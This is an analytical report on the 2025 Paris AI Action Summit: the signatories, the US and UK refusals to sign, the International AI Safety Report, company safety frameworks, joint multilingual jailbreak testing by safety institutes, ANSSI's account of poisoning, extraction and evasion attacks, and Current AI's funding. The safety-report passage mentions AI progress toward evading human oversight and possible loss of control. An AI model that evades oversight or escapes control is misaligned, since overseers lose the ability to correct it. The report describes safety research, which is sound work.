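The day after the vote, the Council recirculated the text with what it called a minor update in the title. In this version, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In both the January draft and the published statement, they instead "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums. So the EU's members seem to have approved a sentence that the signatories did not adopt.

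The summit's working group on global governance, which included 29 states, did the mapping over seven months of meetings held to look for points of consensus and chart the needs of AI governance. Its chairs, Singh and Verdier, described this work separately in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The final text drops the reference to the mapping, and so gives the summit less credit on governance than the version the Europeans had. The reason for the omission is unclear. A government may have objected, or someone may have gone back to an older file.

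### Counting the signatories

Published counts of the signatories range from 58 to 61 countries, mostly because the Élysée issued two lists with the same date.

The list in its English release has 73 numbered entries. The first 58 are countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list names only 57. The other 15 are organisations, including the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the French research institute Inria, the European consumer body BEUC and the company Hugging Face. The French version lists Estonia once, adds Cambodia and drops all the organisations except the European Union and the African Union Commission. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has the same 58 countries and two regional bodies as the French version, 60 signatories in all.

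That is probably where the "60 countries" in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* came from. The Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, counted 60 national governments and added the EU and the African Union, so it seems to have counted the two bodies twice. CSIS's count of 61 "countries and regional blocs" is one more than the official list. Climate Action, a sustainability website, gave 63 signatories, including 61 countries. Other governments may have joined later, but the two official lists confirm only Cambodia's addition. The best-supported count is 58 countries plus two regional bodies.

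CSIS called the statement the most inclusive of the series, comparing it with 29 signatories at Bletchley and 11 in Seoul. Those counts exaggerate the difference. Only the Seoul leaders' declaration had 11 signatories, and 27 countries and the EU backed the ministers' statement the next day. The Paris list also names all 27 EU members as well as the EU itself. Of the 34 countries on it that had not signed at Bletchley or Seoul in their own name, 21 were EU members that the bloc had already represented. The other 13, which usefully widened support, especially in Africa, were Armenia, Cambodia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Monaco, Morocco, Norway, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican.

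Six countries that had joined the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the Paris list of signatories: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only the British and American absences attracted much attention.

### The American refusal

JD Vance spoke for about 15 minutes at the leaders' session on 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said that American AI would remain the "gold standard" and that the United States wanted to be other countries' partner of choice. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that American AI would stay free of "ideological bias" and would not become a tool for censorship. The administration would favour a "pro-worker" path, he said, because AI would make people more productive and never replace them.

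Most of Vance's complaints were about European law. He criticised the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, for making American companies police "so-called misinformation", and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, for burdening small firms with legal costs. He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that he also warned his audience against cheap technology from authoritarian states, apparently meaning China. Vance then left before the speeches by Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

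Vance's best-known line was that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He added that not all safety concerns "go out the window". Hodges (2025) noted this qualification in a sympathetic opinion piece, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

The speech explains the administration's attitude better than it explains the refusal. The Paris statement would not have required the United States to regulate anything, and the word "regulation" does not occur in it. The Law Gazette reported that Washington declined to give its reasons. CSIS cites reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, lists their objections as existential risk, environmental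 impact and a role for the UN. The final statement mentions the environment and the UN, but neither it nor the January draft mentions existential risk, so that objection must have concerned an earlier draft or something said in the negotiations.

A person close to the organisers had expected the refusal, according to PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025), which summarises reporting by Reuters. It was still awkward for France, which had moved a long way towards the American position without getting the American signature. Macron also wanted less red tape, and CSIS thought the Trump administration clearly agreed with his shift from risks to opportunity and investment.

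### The British refusal

The British government, by contrast, thought the declaration did too little. A spokesperson told the BBC that the government "agreed with much of" the declaration but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". Britain signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so the environmental language cannot have been the obstacle.

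Five months later, a minister repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, and added that the government still intended to bring in AI legislation (Twycross, 2025). Britain's official position on regulation therefore differed from Vance's.

Many people still suspected that Britain was following the United States. Downing Street denied it and said the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that signing the draft would not be in the new American administration's interest, and that if it refused, Britain should "strongly consider" doing the same. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed Britain's refusal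 partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with the United States.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the British government disagreed with. That makes sense if the government objected to what the statement left out. Britain had hosted the summit that put catastrophic misuse on the agenda, and the Paris statement has no passage on national security. But an omission is usually a weak reason for refusing to sign. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had backed the same safety language in Seoul, and all four signed in Paris. According to PYMNTS, a British government source also told Reuters that Britain could not get particular wording changed, but the source did not identify the wording. The government's stated reason is plausible, but it probably was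 not the only one.

It would have been hard to satisfy both Britain and the United States. Britain wanted more detail on global governance, which would have given the United States more to object to, since it already disliked the references to the UN. A paragraph on national security might have been easier to agree on, because Vance had warned about hostile governments and their technology. The January draft had no such paragraph, and the French did not add one.

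## What happened to the safety work begun at Bletchley and Seoul

Three pieces of safety work were due at the Paris summit. Scientists were finishing the report on AI risks that governments had requested at Bletchley, companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and the new safety institutes had begun to test models together. The Paris statement barely covered this work, but most of the people doing it continued.

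### The International AI Safety Report

Ninety-six experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, produced the first full *International AI Safety Report*, published at the end of January 2025. Thirty governments, including those of China and the United States, nominated members of an advisory panel, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. France chose Guillaume Avrin, its national coordinator for AI. A separate group of researchers did most of the writing. The UK's AI Safety Institute supplied most of the secretariat, but the British government agreed to leave the content entirely to the writers. The report makes no policy recommendations.

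The International AI Safety Report sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects on society. The systemic risks covered jobs, the environment, market concentration and the gap between the few countries that develop AI and the rest. These were also French priorities, so the report had more in common with the Paris programme than its title suggests.

The experts thought the evidence on misuse was getting stronger. Researchers had built AI systems that found and exploited some software vulnerabilities on their own. With human help, such systems had also found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. It was still unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more from this.

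The findings on biological weapons were more worrying than the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's had been ten months earlier. In newer experiments, an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than human specialists with internet access did. One company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". The experts added that anyone trying to build such a weapon would still need substantial resources and skill, and that they could not assess the danger fully because much of the research is classified.

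Experts were more divided over loss of control. The International AI Safety Report described a broad consensus that the AI of the time was not capable enough to escape human control. But some experts thought it implausible that this would happen within several years, others thought it likely, and others thought the probability was modest but the harm could be severe enough to deserve attention. Researchers had seen "modest" progress in abilities that such a scenario would probably require, such as using computers autonomously, breaking into digital systems and evading human oversight.

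These disagreements led to what the experts called an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt rules that turn out to be useless, while those that wait for proof may find it is too late to protect anyone. Bengio's note at the front illustrated the problem. After the writers finished in early December 2024, OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than earlier models on several hard tests. Bengio admitted that until recently he had thought one of those results was out of reach.

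The French and British ministers for AI, Clara Chappaz and Peter Kyle, wrote in a joint foreword that "there will be no adoption of this technology without safety" and that the report would lay the foundation for important discussions in Paris.

It is less clear how much the report was discussed at the summit. The UK government records that it was presented there. According to *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), an analysis by the consultancy DGA Group, the organisers removed panels on AI safety from the official programme at the last minute and moved a panel on the report's findings to a side event. Bengio presented the report at an invitation-only meeting on the evening of 11 February, which the French think tank Renaissance Numérique held with Microsoft and the business association Impact AI. The meeting's programme, *AI Evaluation & Learning from High-Stakes Industries & Technologies*, lists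 a ten-minute slot for Bengio, followed by an hour-long panel on what AI developers could learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear energy.

The report also had no permanent host. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology had said that Britain would keep running the secretariat, with Bengio as chair for 2025, until governments agreed on a long-term international host. The Paris signatories did not offer one, but repeated their support for a separate scientific panel at the UN.

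Bengio's team nevertheless kept publishing, and the British government still supplied the secretariat. In October 2025 the team issued a first "key update", *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), on new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed in February 2026. Over 100 experts guided it, focusing on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI's capabilities. TIME reported on the day of its release that the United States had withheld its support.

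### The companies' safety frameworks

Each of the 16 Seoul signatories had promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. A safety framework is a company's own policy for deciding when a model has become too dangerous and what to do about it. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes the basic steps in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as testing models for severe risks and then reducing those risks through information security, safeguards on use and internal accountability.

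Under the framework it was using at the time of the Paris summit, for example, OpenAI rated its models "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. It could release a model only if the rating was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and it had to stop developing a model that was still "critical" with safeguards. The increase from "low" to "medium" in the *International AI Safety Report* was on this scale, and a further increase to "high" would have blocked a release.

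At most ten of the 16 original companies met the deadline. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, but two of these were among the four that joined the commitments later. The other ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The number on 11 February may have been lower, because METR made its count after the summit.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also shows that four companies that had signed in Seoul still had no framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu AI. Mistral's lack of one was awkward for the French hosts. IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices.

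In its press kit, the French government had called the summit an opportunity "to take stock" of the companies' voluntary commitments. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet for the British defence think tank RUSI, reported that the programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks. A company that missed the deadline therefore did not have to explain why at the summit to the governments that had received its promise.

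The plan for risk thresholds fared worse. The companies had agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. According to a news report carried by Nordot, "trusted actors", possibly including governments, would help define these limits before the Paris summit. Governments had separately promised to work on their own proposals. But in January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* still listed "sensible risk thresholds" among the questions that needed more research, and the Paris signatories did not adopt any, which left each company to set its own.

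Outsiders did not necessarily learn much from a published framework either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the 12 published policies, found commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or to check whether it had kept its word. The median framework scored about 18%, while a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%. The scores depend on the assessors' criteria, but the comparison with peers is useful because it uses only practices that some company had already adopted.

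### INESIA and the network of institutes

France had agreed in Seoul to work with other countries' safety institutes but did not yet have an institute of its own. Chappaz opened one on 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit. It is called INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, and it brings together four existing public bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
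- Inria, the national research institute for digital science
- PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the Directorate General for Enterprise lead INESIA jointly, so both the security and economic sides of the French state are involved. According to LNE (2025), INESIA's missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, secure advanced models, and support regulators. The founders already had experience, as LNE alone had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. However, much of that work was on systems for language, images or robotics, which is different from testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

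The international network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network held its second meeting during the Paris summit, according to *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and published the results of a joint test.

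Singapore and Japan led the part of the test on languages, which examined whether a model's safeguards still work when someone asks for help in a language such as Telugu or Kiswahili instead of English. Members translated questions into ten languages, creating 6,000 new prompts, and put them to two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The prompts concerned crime, privacy, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and human speakers of each language then checked the grades.

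The automatic grades looked roughly similar across languages, except in some categories such as privacy. But human reviewers disagreed with those grades in several languages, especially ones with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. This is a problem for anyone who wants to test safeguards cheaply around the world, because the automatic grader may be least reliable in the languages where testers most need it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) cautions that the questions were run only once in each language and that some languages had few reviewers.

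The UK led a second part on hacking. Testers gave Mistral Large 40 cybersecurity tasks in both English and Korean, with ten attempts at each version, for 800 samples. They also ran a French set of 13,000 prompts ten times, for another 130,000 samples. Agreeing on the software and instructions beforehand saved much time compared with the November test. The members published lessons about method and did not judge whether either model was safe to release.

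A fuller account of the language test, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), came out almost a year later. By then the network had run a third test, on agents, which are AI programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It published this test in Vancouver in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the members looked at cybersecurity, fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and found that small changes in a test's design could significantly change its results.

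China was not a member, but it officially introduced its own counterpart at the summit. DGA Group calls it the China AI Safety and Development Network and reports that a sizeable delegation from China's AI safety community came to Paris with Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing.

### New names in Britain and abroad

Three days after the summit, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. DGA Group thought that the government also wanted to avoid the word "safety", which the Trump administration associated with issues such as bias.

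The institute continued to work on the risk of losing control of AI. In a statement to Parliament on 24 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government cited Bengio's report as a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. It called the institute critical to dealing with these risks and promised that the institute would test open and closed models, wherever they came from.

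The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK took over as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, and all ten members, including the United States, were still listed. The new name describes the members' work fairly accurately, because they had been working out how to test models since San Francisco and had never had the power to stop a release.

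### What the trust track delivered

The best-documented results of the summit's "trust in AI" track are in cybersecurity and came from ANSSI. The agency's press release, *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), lists a risk analysis, a crisis exercise and a meeting of the heads of partner agencies. Nineteen international partners and five French public bodies co-signed the risk analysis, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk approach*.

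ANSSI's main point was that an AI system is still software, so ordinary attacks, such as stealing an administrator's account, remain the most credible threat to it. It then described three kinds of attack that are specific to AI:

- In poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data or the model. A security camera system might, for example, learn to treat anyone wearing a certain colour as harmless.
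- In extraction, an attacker recovers confidential data from a finished system, such as a drug company's formulas.
- In evasion, an attacker alters what goes into the system, for instance by changing the details of a bank transfer so that a fraud detector lets it through.

ANSSI considered these less likely in the near future than conventional attacks. It was more concerned about what happens after an incident, because it is hard to find out why an AI system has behaved unexpectedly. An organisation may have to do without the system for a long time, and ANSSI advised designers to plan for that.

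On 11 February, nearly 250 specialists in AI and cybersecurity met at the Campus Cyber to practise responding to an attack that had compromised an AI system and its supply chain. France's cybersecurity agency published the lessons that September (ANSSI, 2025). The agency's head, Vincent Strubel, hoped such cooperation would help people judge AI soberly, away from both "merchants of fear" and "merchants of dreams".

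This work is useful, but most of it is about protecting AI systems from attackers, whereas the participants at Bletchley had worried mainly about the harm AI systems could cause or help people cause. The two concerns overlap, since a thief who steals a powerful model can remove its safeguards. But a company could follow all of ANSSI's advice and still release a model that helps someone make a weapon.

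Some governments used the summit to announce safety projects. On 10 February, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, spoke on a panel about trustworthy innovation and launched a pilot that pairs companies using generative AI with firms that specialise in testing it. According to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), a release from Teo's ministry, Singapore also published the results of an exercise in which more than 50 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries tested four models for cultural stereotypes. The official programme therefore included some safety work, though not on the dangers that had dominated Bletchley. ROOST is another example of this more practical safety work.

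### Meetings outside the official programme

Researchers who wanted to discuss the larger dangers mostly did so elsewhere in the city. The biggest event was probably the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), held at OECD headquarters on 6 and 7 February. It was free to attend and streamed online. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the journalist Maria Ressa and the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann.

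An attendee from an American advocacy group wrote in the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) that many speakers thought AI was advancing faster than the government frameworks meant to limit its risks. The association ended the conference with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and companies, before the leaders arrived. The summit's official scientific conference took place on the Saclay plateau on the same two days, so researchers interested in both had to choose one or watch online.

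Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned about existential risks at several other side events. Unlike the side events, the meetings that Australia and Malaysia co-chaired on safe and responsible AI in their region had official status. Campos and Touzet criticized the summit as a whole but thought the side events showed real progress over the previous year in research on managing AI risks.

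IASEAI later returned to Paris for its second conference, this time at UNESCO's headquarters. Participants discussed international "red lines" that no AI developer should cross, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference*.

### New Delhi and Geneva

Shortly after Paris, DGA Group reported, based on conversations with senior figures, that India intended to put "safety" back into the title of the next summit. India chose "AI Impact Summit" instead. The scientific report continued, and Bengio's team released its second edition on 3 February 2026 to inform the discussions in New Delhi later that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

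The institutes' network also planned to meet at the New Delhi summit to compare lessons and try out its methods on real uses of AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out what the members already agreed on, including that testers should decide an evaluation's purpose before running it and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The members had not settled how much to publish when the details could help someone misuse a model, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

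They turned some of this into a first guide to good practice, completed in time for a meeting in Seoul in the summer of 2026. INESIA contributed a paper on what to test when time, computing power and staff are short. It recommended identifying which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then starting with light tests and going further only if those find something. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as help for independent evaluators, so the guide does not oblige any developer to give them access.

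Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its government has set two priorities, to seize the opportunities of AI and to foster "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". It has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to shape the programme. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications announced these plans in August 2026 but did not mention Bengio's report, the institutes' network or the Seoul commitments. The programme can still change as AI develops, and the Swiss will hold public consultations and preparatory events before the summit.

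## How Current AI was designed and funded

Macron launched Current AI, the platform named in the Paris statement, on the second day of the summit. Unlike most of what governments announced in Paris, it had its own budget, with about $400 million in commitments. Its founders wanted it to pay for things that many people need from AI but that companies have little reason to provide.

### Goods that nobody pays for

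Suppose clinics in East Africa need an AI system that understands patients speaking Kiswahili. Someone would first have to record thousands of conversations, transcribe them and remove the personal details. A company that paid for this and published the recordings would be giving them to its competitors for free. If it kept them private, the clinics would depend on a single supplier, and the company might still lose money because the clinics could not pay much. Probably nobody would make the recordings, even if they were worth far more to patients than they cost.

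Audits have a similar problem. An AI developer has little reason to fund an investigation that may embarrass it, and the people who would benefit from the findings are too numerous and scattered to share the cost. Software tools are a partial exception, since companies publish many of them when this suits their business, but they can stop when it no longer does.

Governments and charities do fund such work, usually through small, separate programmes. Before the summit, the French organisers argued that this fragmentation and a shortage of data were holding back work on problems such as cancer. They also feared that progress in AI would stay within a few private companies and leave most countries with no influence over it. Fragmentation was still a problem in August 2026, when Current AI's job advert *Chief Operating Officer* (2026) described efforts around the world as "not always co-ordinated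 or additive".

Public-interest AI means data, models, tools and services built for general benefit, usually shared openly and not funded for profit. Companies can build it too, because it is defined by its purpose. The white paper *Public AI* goes further and calls for new public infrastructure, arguing that AI systems grew out of decades of public research but are now controlled by a handful of unaccountable firms.

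"Digital public good" is a narrower term than "public-interest AI". The United Nations uses it for open software, data, AI models, standards and content that respect privacy, do no harm and help meet its development goals. Hospital records that only approved researchers may use could therefore count as public-interest AI without being a digital public good. People at the Paris summit often used the two terms interchangeably.

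Shortly before the summit, Bouverot illustrated the value of public data with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Its predictions can speed up research and the search for new drugs. Google DeepMind trained it on a large public database of findings that biologists had submitted over decades. A single laboratory could hardly have produced all that data, and nobody could have justified the cost by citing an AI model that did not yet exist. "We need to enable more databases like this," Bouverot said.

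It is a good example, though slightly awkward for Current AI, because the public paid for much of the data but one of the world's richest companies built the model. Public data can lead to discoveries that benefit everyone without giving many more people the means to build AI.

### What a grant would buy

The launch release, Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), sets out three areas for funding: data, openness and accountability.

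Martin Tisné, the summit's envoy for public-interest AI and the founder of Current AI, thought that data rather than computing power was the bottleneck (Kahn, 2025, *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*). Much of the data a researcher would need to train a model on cancer, or on the effects of government policy, is not on the internet. Governments hold some of it in forms that outsiders cannot easily use, and they could also create data that private companies cannot.

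A data grant might therefore pay a group of hospitals to put their records into one format, remove patients' names and let approved researchers train models on the records without copying them. It might also pay people to record and translate a language that existing models handle badly. The French Foreign Ministry's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025) describes the first kind of project as sharing data "under control". Control is important because hospitals cannot publish patients' records for anyone to use, as biologists can with the structure of a protein.

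To promote openness, Current AI planned to support open standards and tools. A grant could pay programmers to maintain free software that many AI projects rely on, or pay a team to train a small model for one use. Tisné preferred smaller models partly because their developers can check them for bias more easily and they tend to use less energy. Small, specialised models also largely avoid the main worry about open release, which is that nobody can take back a powerful model once it is out.

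Mitchell Baker, the chair of the Mozilla Foundation, told Computer Weekly (*Two major AI initiatives launched*, 2025) that people at Bletchley had treated open-source AI as a risk, while in Paris there was growing recognition that openness was "essential" to safety. Openness can help, since outsiders can inspect an open system. But Current AI's plans do not really test her claim, because its founders were not proposing to release anything close to the frontier.

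Accountability grants would go to people who examine AI systems from outside. For instance, an auditor might test whether a hiring model treats women worse than men, or a research group might develop a way to measure a model's environmental impact. Current AI also wanted to fund public engagement, and the French Foreign Ministry mentions tools for AI safety and the protection of children. Most of this work addresses harms that people can already observe. Catastrophic misuse and loss of control are not among the priorities in the launch release.

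Macron also said in the same release that Current AI would give its partners access to computing power, and the Paris statement lists this among the platform's tasks. But none of the three areas covers it, and Tisné did not think it was the main obstacle. The French had already dropped the Commission's idea of asking big investors to share 1% of their computing power, so Current AI would probably have had to buy what it gave away, and a few hundred million dollars would not buy much at the price of advanced chips.

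### The backers

Current AI named seven "core partners" at the launch:

- one government, that of France
- two companies, Google and Salesforce
- four philanthropic organisations: AI Collaborative, the Ford Foundation, the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation

AI Collaborative is part of the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Current AI also had five "supporters" below the core partners: Hugging Face, Instacart, the Norrsken Foundation, and the AI companies Pleias and Sakana AI. Kahn inferred from the different label that they had probably committed less money. Another 11 "champions", including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, had signed an open letter of support that did not commit them to paying anything.

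The nine "country partners" in the release were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. The Paris statement also lists nine founding members, but with India in place of Switzerland. Current AI mentioned eight governments in one version of its release and ten in another. Desmarais, in *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit*, counted eleven and named Slovakia, presumably meaning Slovenia. Ten is the best-supported number, because the two lists of nine together name ten countries and the French Foreign Ministry gave the same total in May 2025.

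According to the ministry, the ten governments signed a charter committing them to support the partnership and defend AI in the public interest, which they could do without spending anything. The release attributes part of the $400 million to "other leading governments", so some of the ten besides France may have contributed, but only France has a published figure. Chile, Finland, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland are best described as political supporters until there is evidence of payments.

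Their support still mattered to France, which wanted the partnership to look like more than a French project. Tisné told Kahn that countries other than the United States and China had more in common than they realised. A year later he called for a "non-aligned movement" around open AI in *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), which the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French think tank, published before the New Delhi summit. Germany and Kenya both depend heavily on foreign AI, but Germany can afford to do far more about it, and a common fund makes most sense if the richer members pay more.

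### The money

Current AI's $400 million was the total from all its backers, though it is sometimes attributed to France alone. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, from July 2026, puts the French contribution at €100 million, while others have reported it as $100 million. At the exchange rate Desmarais used during the summit, €100 million was worth about $103 million, so France supplied roughly a quarter of the total on either figure. The French Foreign Ministry gave the total as 400 million euros, but it was about €387 million.

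The partners hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Lomas's *Google-backed public interest AI partnership launches with $400M+ for open ecosystem building* describes this as money on top of the first $400 million, but Current AI and the MacArthur Foundation, one of the founding funders, both gave $2.5 billion as the total, which left $2.1 billion to raise.

Spread evenly over five years, the target comes to $500 million a year, close to the €500 million a year that the Commission proposed for its fund in 2024. Bouverot expected governments to provide half the money, and industry and philanthropy a quarter each. The table applies this split to the launch money and the full target.

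| Source | Intended share | Share of $400 million | Share of $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 50% | $200 million | $1.25 billion |
| Industry | 25% | $100 million | $625 million |
| Philanthropy | 25% | $100 million | $625 million |

If the launch money had followed this plan, other governments would have contributed about $97 million between them, nearly as much as France. Since none of them has a published contribution, it seems more likely that the first round relied on foundations and companies. If France was the only government to pay, private donors supplied almost three-quarters of the money. Meeting the full target on Bouverot's terms would require $1.25 billion from governments, and the French contribution covers about 8% of that.

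Fundraising appears to have been slow. In July 2025 Current AI claimed "over $400 million" in backing, and a year later The Next Web reported commitments of a little more than $400 million. At an even pace toward their target, the partners would have raised about $700 million by then. They may have secured money they had not yet announced, but the public total had barely changed in 17 months.

It is also unclear how much of the $400 million Current AI can spend as it likes. Kahn called the sum an endowment, which normally means capital invested to provide income. At a 5% return, $400 million would provide $20 million a year. But the backers had made commitments, which Lomas calls pledges, and they wanted Current AI to spend the capital, not just the income from it. Current AI's August 2026 advert described the $400 million as "direct and aligned" funding. Donors usually call money "aligned"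 when they spend it on shared goals through their own programmes. If Current AI meant that, part of the total will never pass through its accounts.

Counting aligned money is not necessarily misleading. Tisné told Computer Weekly that he wanted a financial vehicle to act as a "North Star" for public financing, and if other funders choose better projects because of Current AI, it has helped to reduce the fragmentation it set out to fix. But Current AI would have much more power to choose projects if the $400 million were in its own account than if it were spread across several donors' budgets. According to the advert, candidates should have built an organisation with at least about €30 million in revenue or funding. That figure may be a better guide to Current AI's size over the next few years, though it is only a hint.

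Even the full $400 million is tiny beside the €109 billion in private investment pledges that France announced the same week. Lomas converts the pledges to about $112 billion and calls Current AI's budget "small beer" by comparison. The $400 million is about 0.36% of that total, and the $2.5 billion target would be a little over 2%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of the €109 billion was for data centres, which cost far more than a good dataset. If Tisné is right that data is the bottleneck, a few hundred million dollars could achieve a lot. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital was pleased that there was any budget at all. He told Computer Weekly that the world had plenty of ethics committees and think tanks, but had not previously had a public institution that creates public AI assets globally. Still, Current AI cannot match what the large companies spend, so it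 has to choose projects that other people will build on.

### Legal form and control

In February 2025, people called Current AI a foundation, a partnership and an initiative, sometimes in the same article. Tisné's biography at the Groupe d'études géopolitiques more precisely credits him with founding the "Current AI association" during the summit. In French law, a foundation needs assets that its founders give up permanently, whereas an association needs only members with a shared purpose other than profit. An association therefore suited backers who had a launch date and promises but had not yet collected a large sum.

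Current AI built the rest of the organisation after the launch. Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee on 13 May and began looking for its first chief executive on 16 July. According to the job listing, *CEO* (2025), the new head would work with the chair and the board and be "accountable to funders and regulators", a phrase that leaves out the people the grants are supposed to benefit. Ayah Bdeir, who had run Mozilla's AI strategy and founded the educational electronics company littleBits, got the job.

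By August 2026 Current AI was looking for a chief operating officer, its second most senior post. The duties included helping with a "transition to a formal Board of Directors" and with some kind of application for the status of an international organisation in France. That status would suit a body backed by ten governments better than that of an ordinary association. A new organisation can reasonably need time for this, but Current AI had announced its budget in February 2025 and made its first grants in June 2026 without having settled who would ultimately control the money.

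The question matters more than usual because Tisné held several positions. He sat on the French Artificial Intelligence Commission when it proposed an international fund for public-interest AI, then led the summit's working group on public-interest AI as Macron's envoy. At the same time he was chief executive of AI Collaborative, which became one of Current AI's core funders. All Global News' *Google AI Partnership Launches with $400M+ Funding* describes AI Collaborative as a lobby organisation on AI policy. Tisné also founded Current AI and, according to his biography, chairs its board, which must mean the provisional one.

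This probably explains why the fund survived when most of the Commission's other international proposals did not. One person had followed it from the report to the launch and could bring a donor with him. The drawback is that he has represented the government that sponsored the project, one of its donors and the organisation that spends the money. There is no sign that he has misused any of these positions, and he does not run Current AI from day to day. But if AI Collaborative and Current AI disagreed about a grant, he would be on both sides, and an independent board would be the obvious remedy.

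### Money from Google and Salesforce

Google and Salesforce help to fund Current AI. Google is among the companies that dominate AI, and Salesforce sells business software with AI built into it, so it is reasonable to doubt whether Current AI can do much about market concentration. "They're not investors, they're funders," Bdeir said in response, according to The Next Web. Neither company owns a share of Current AI or expects a return from it.

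Her answer deals with profit but leaves out influence. A donor with no shares can still decide whether to give again, and Current AI still has to raise most of its target. Even if Google asked for nothing, staff might avoid a project that could annoy an important funder. The risk is greatest in accountability, where Current AI is supposed to pay for audits of AI systems, some of which its own funders may have built.

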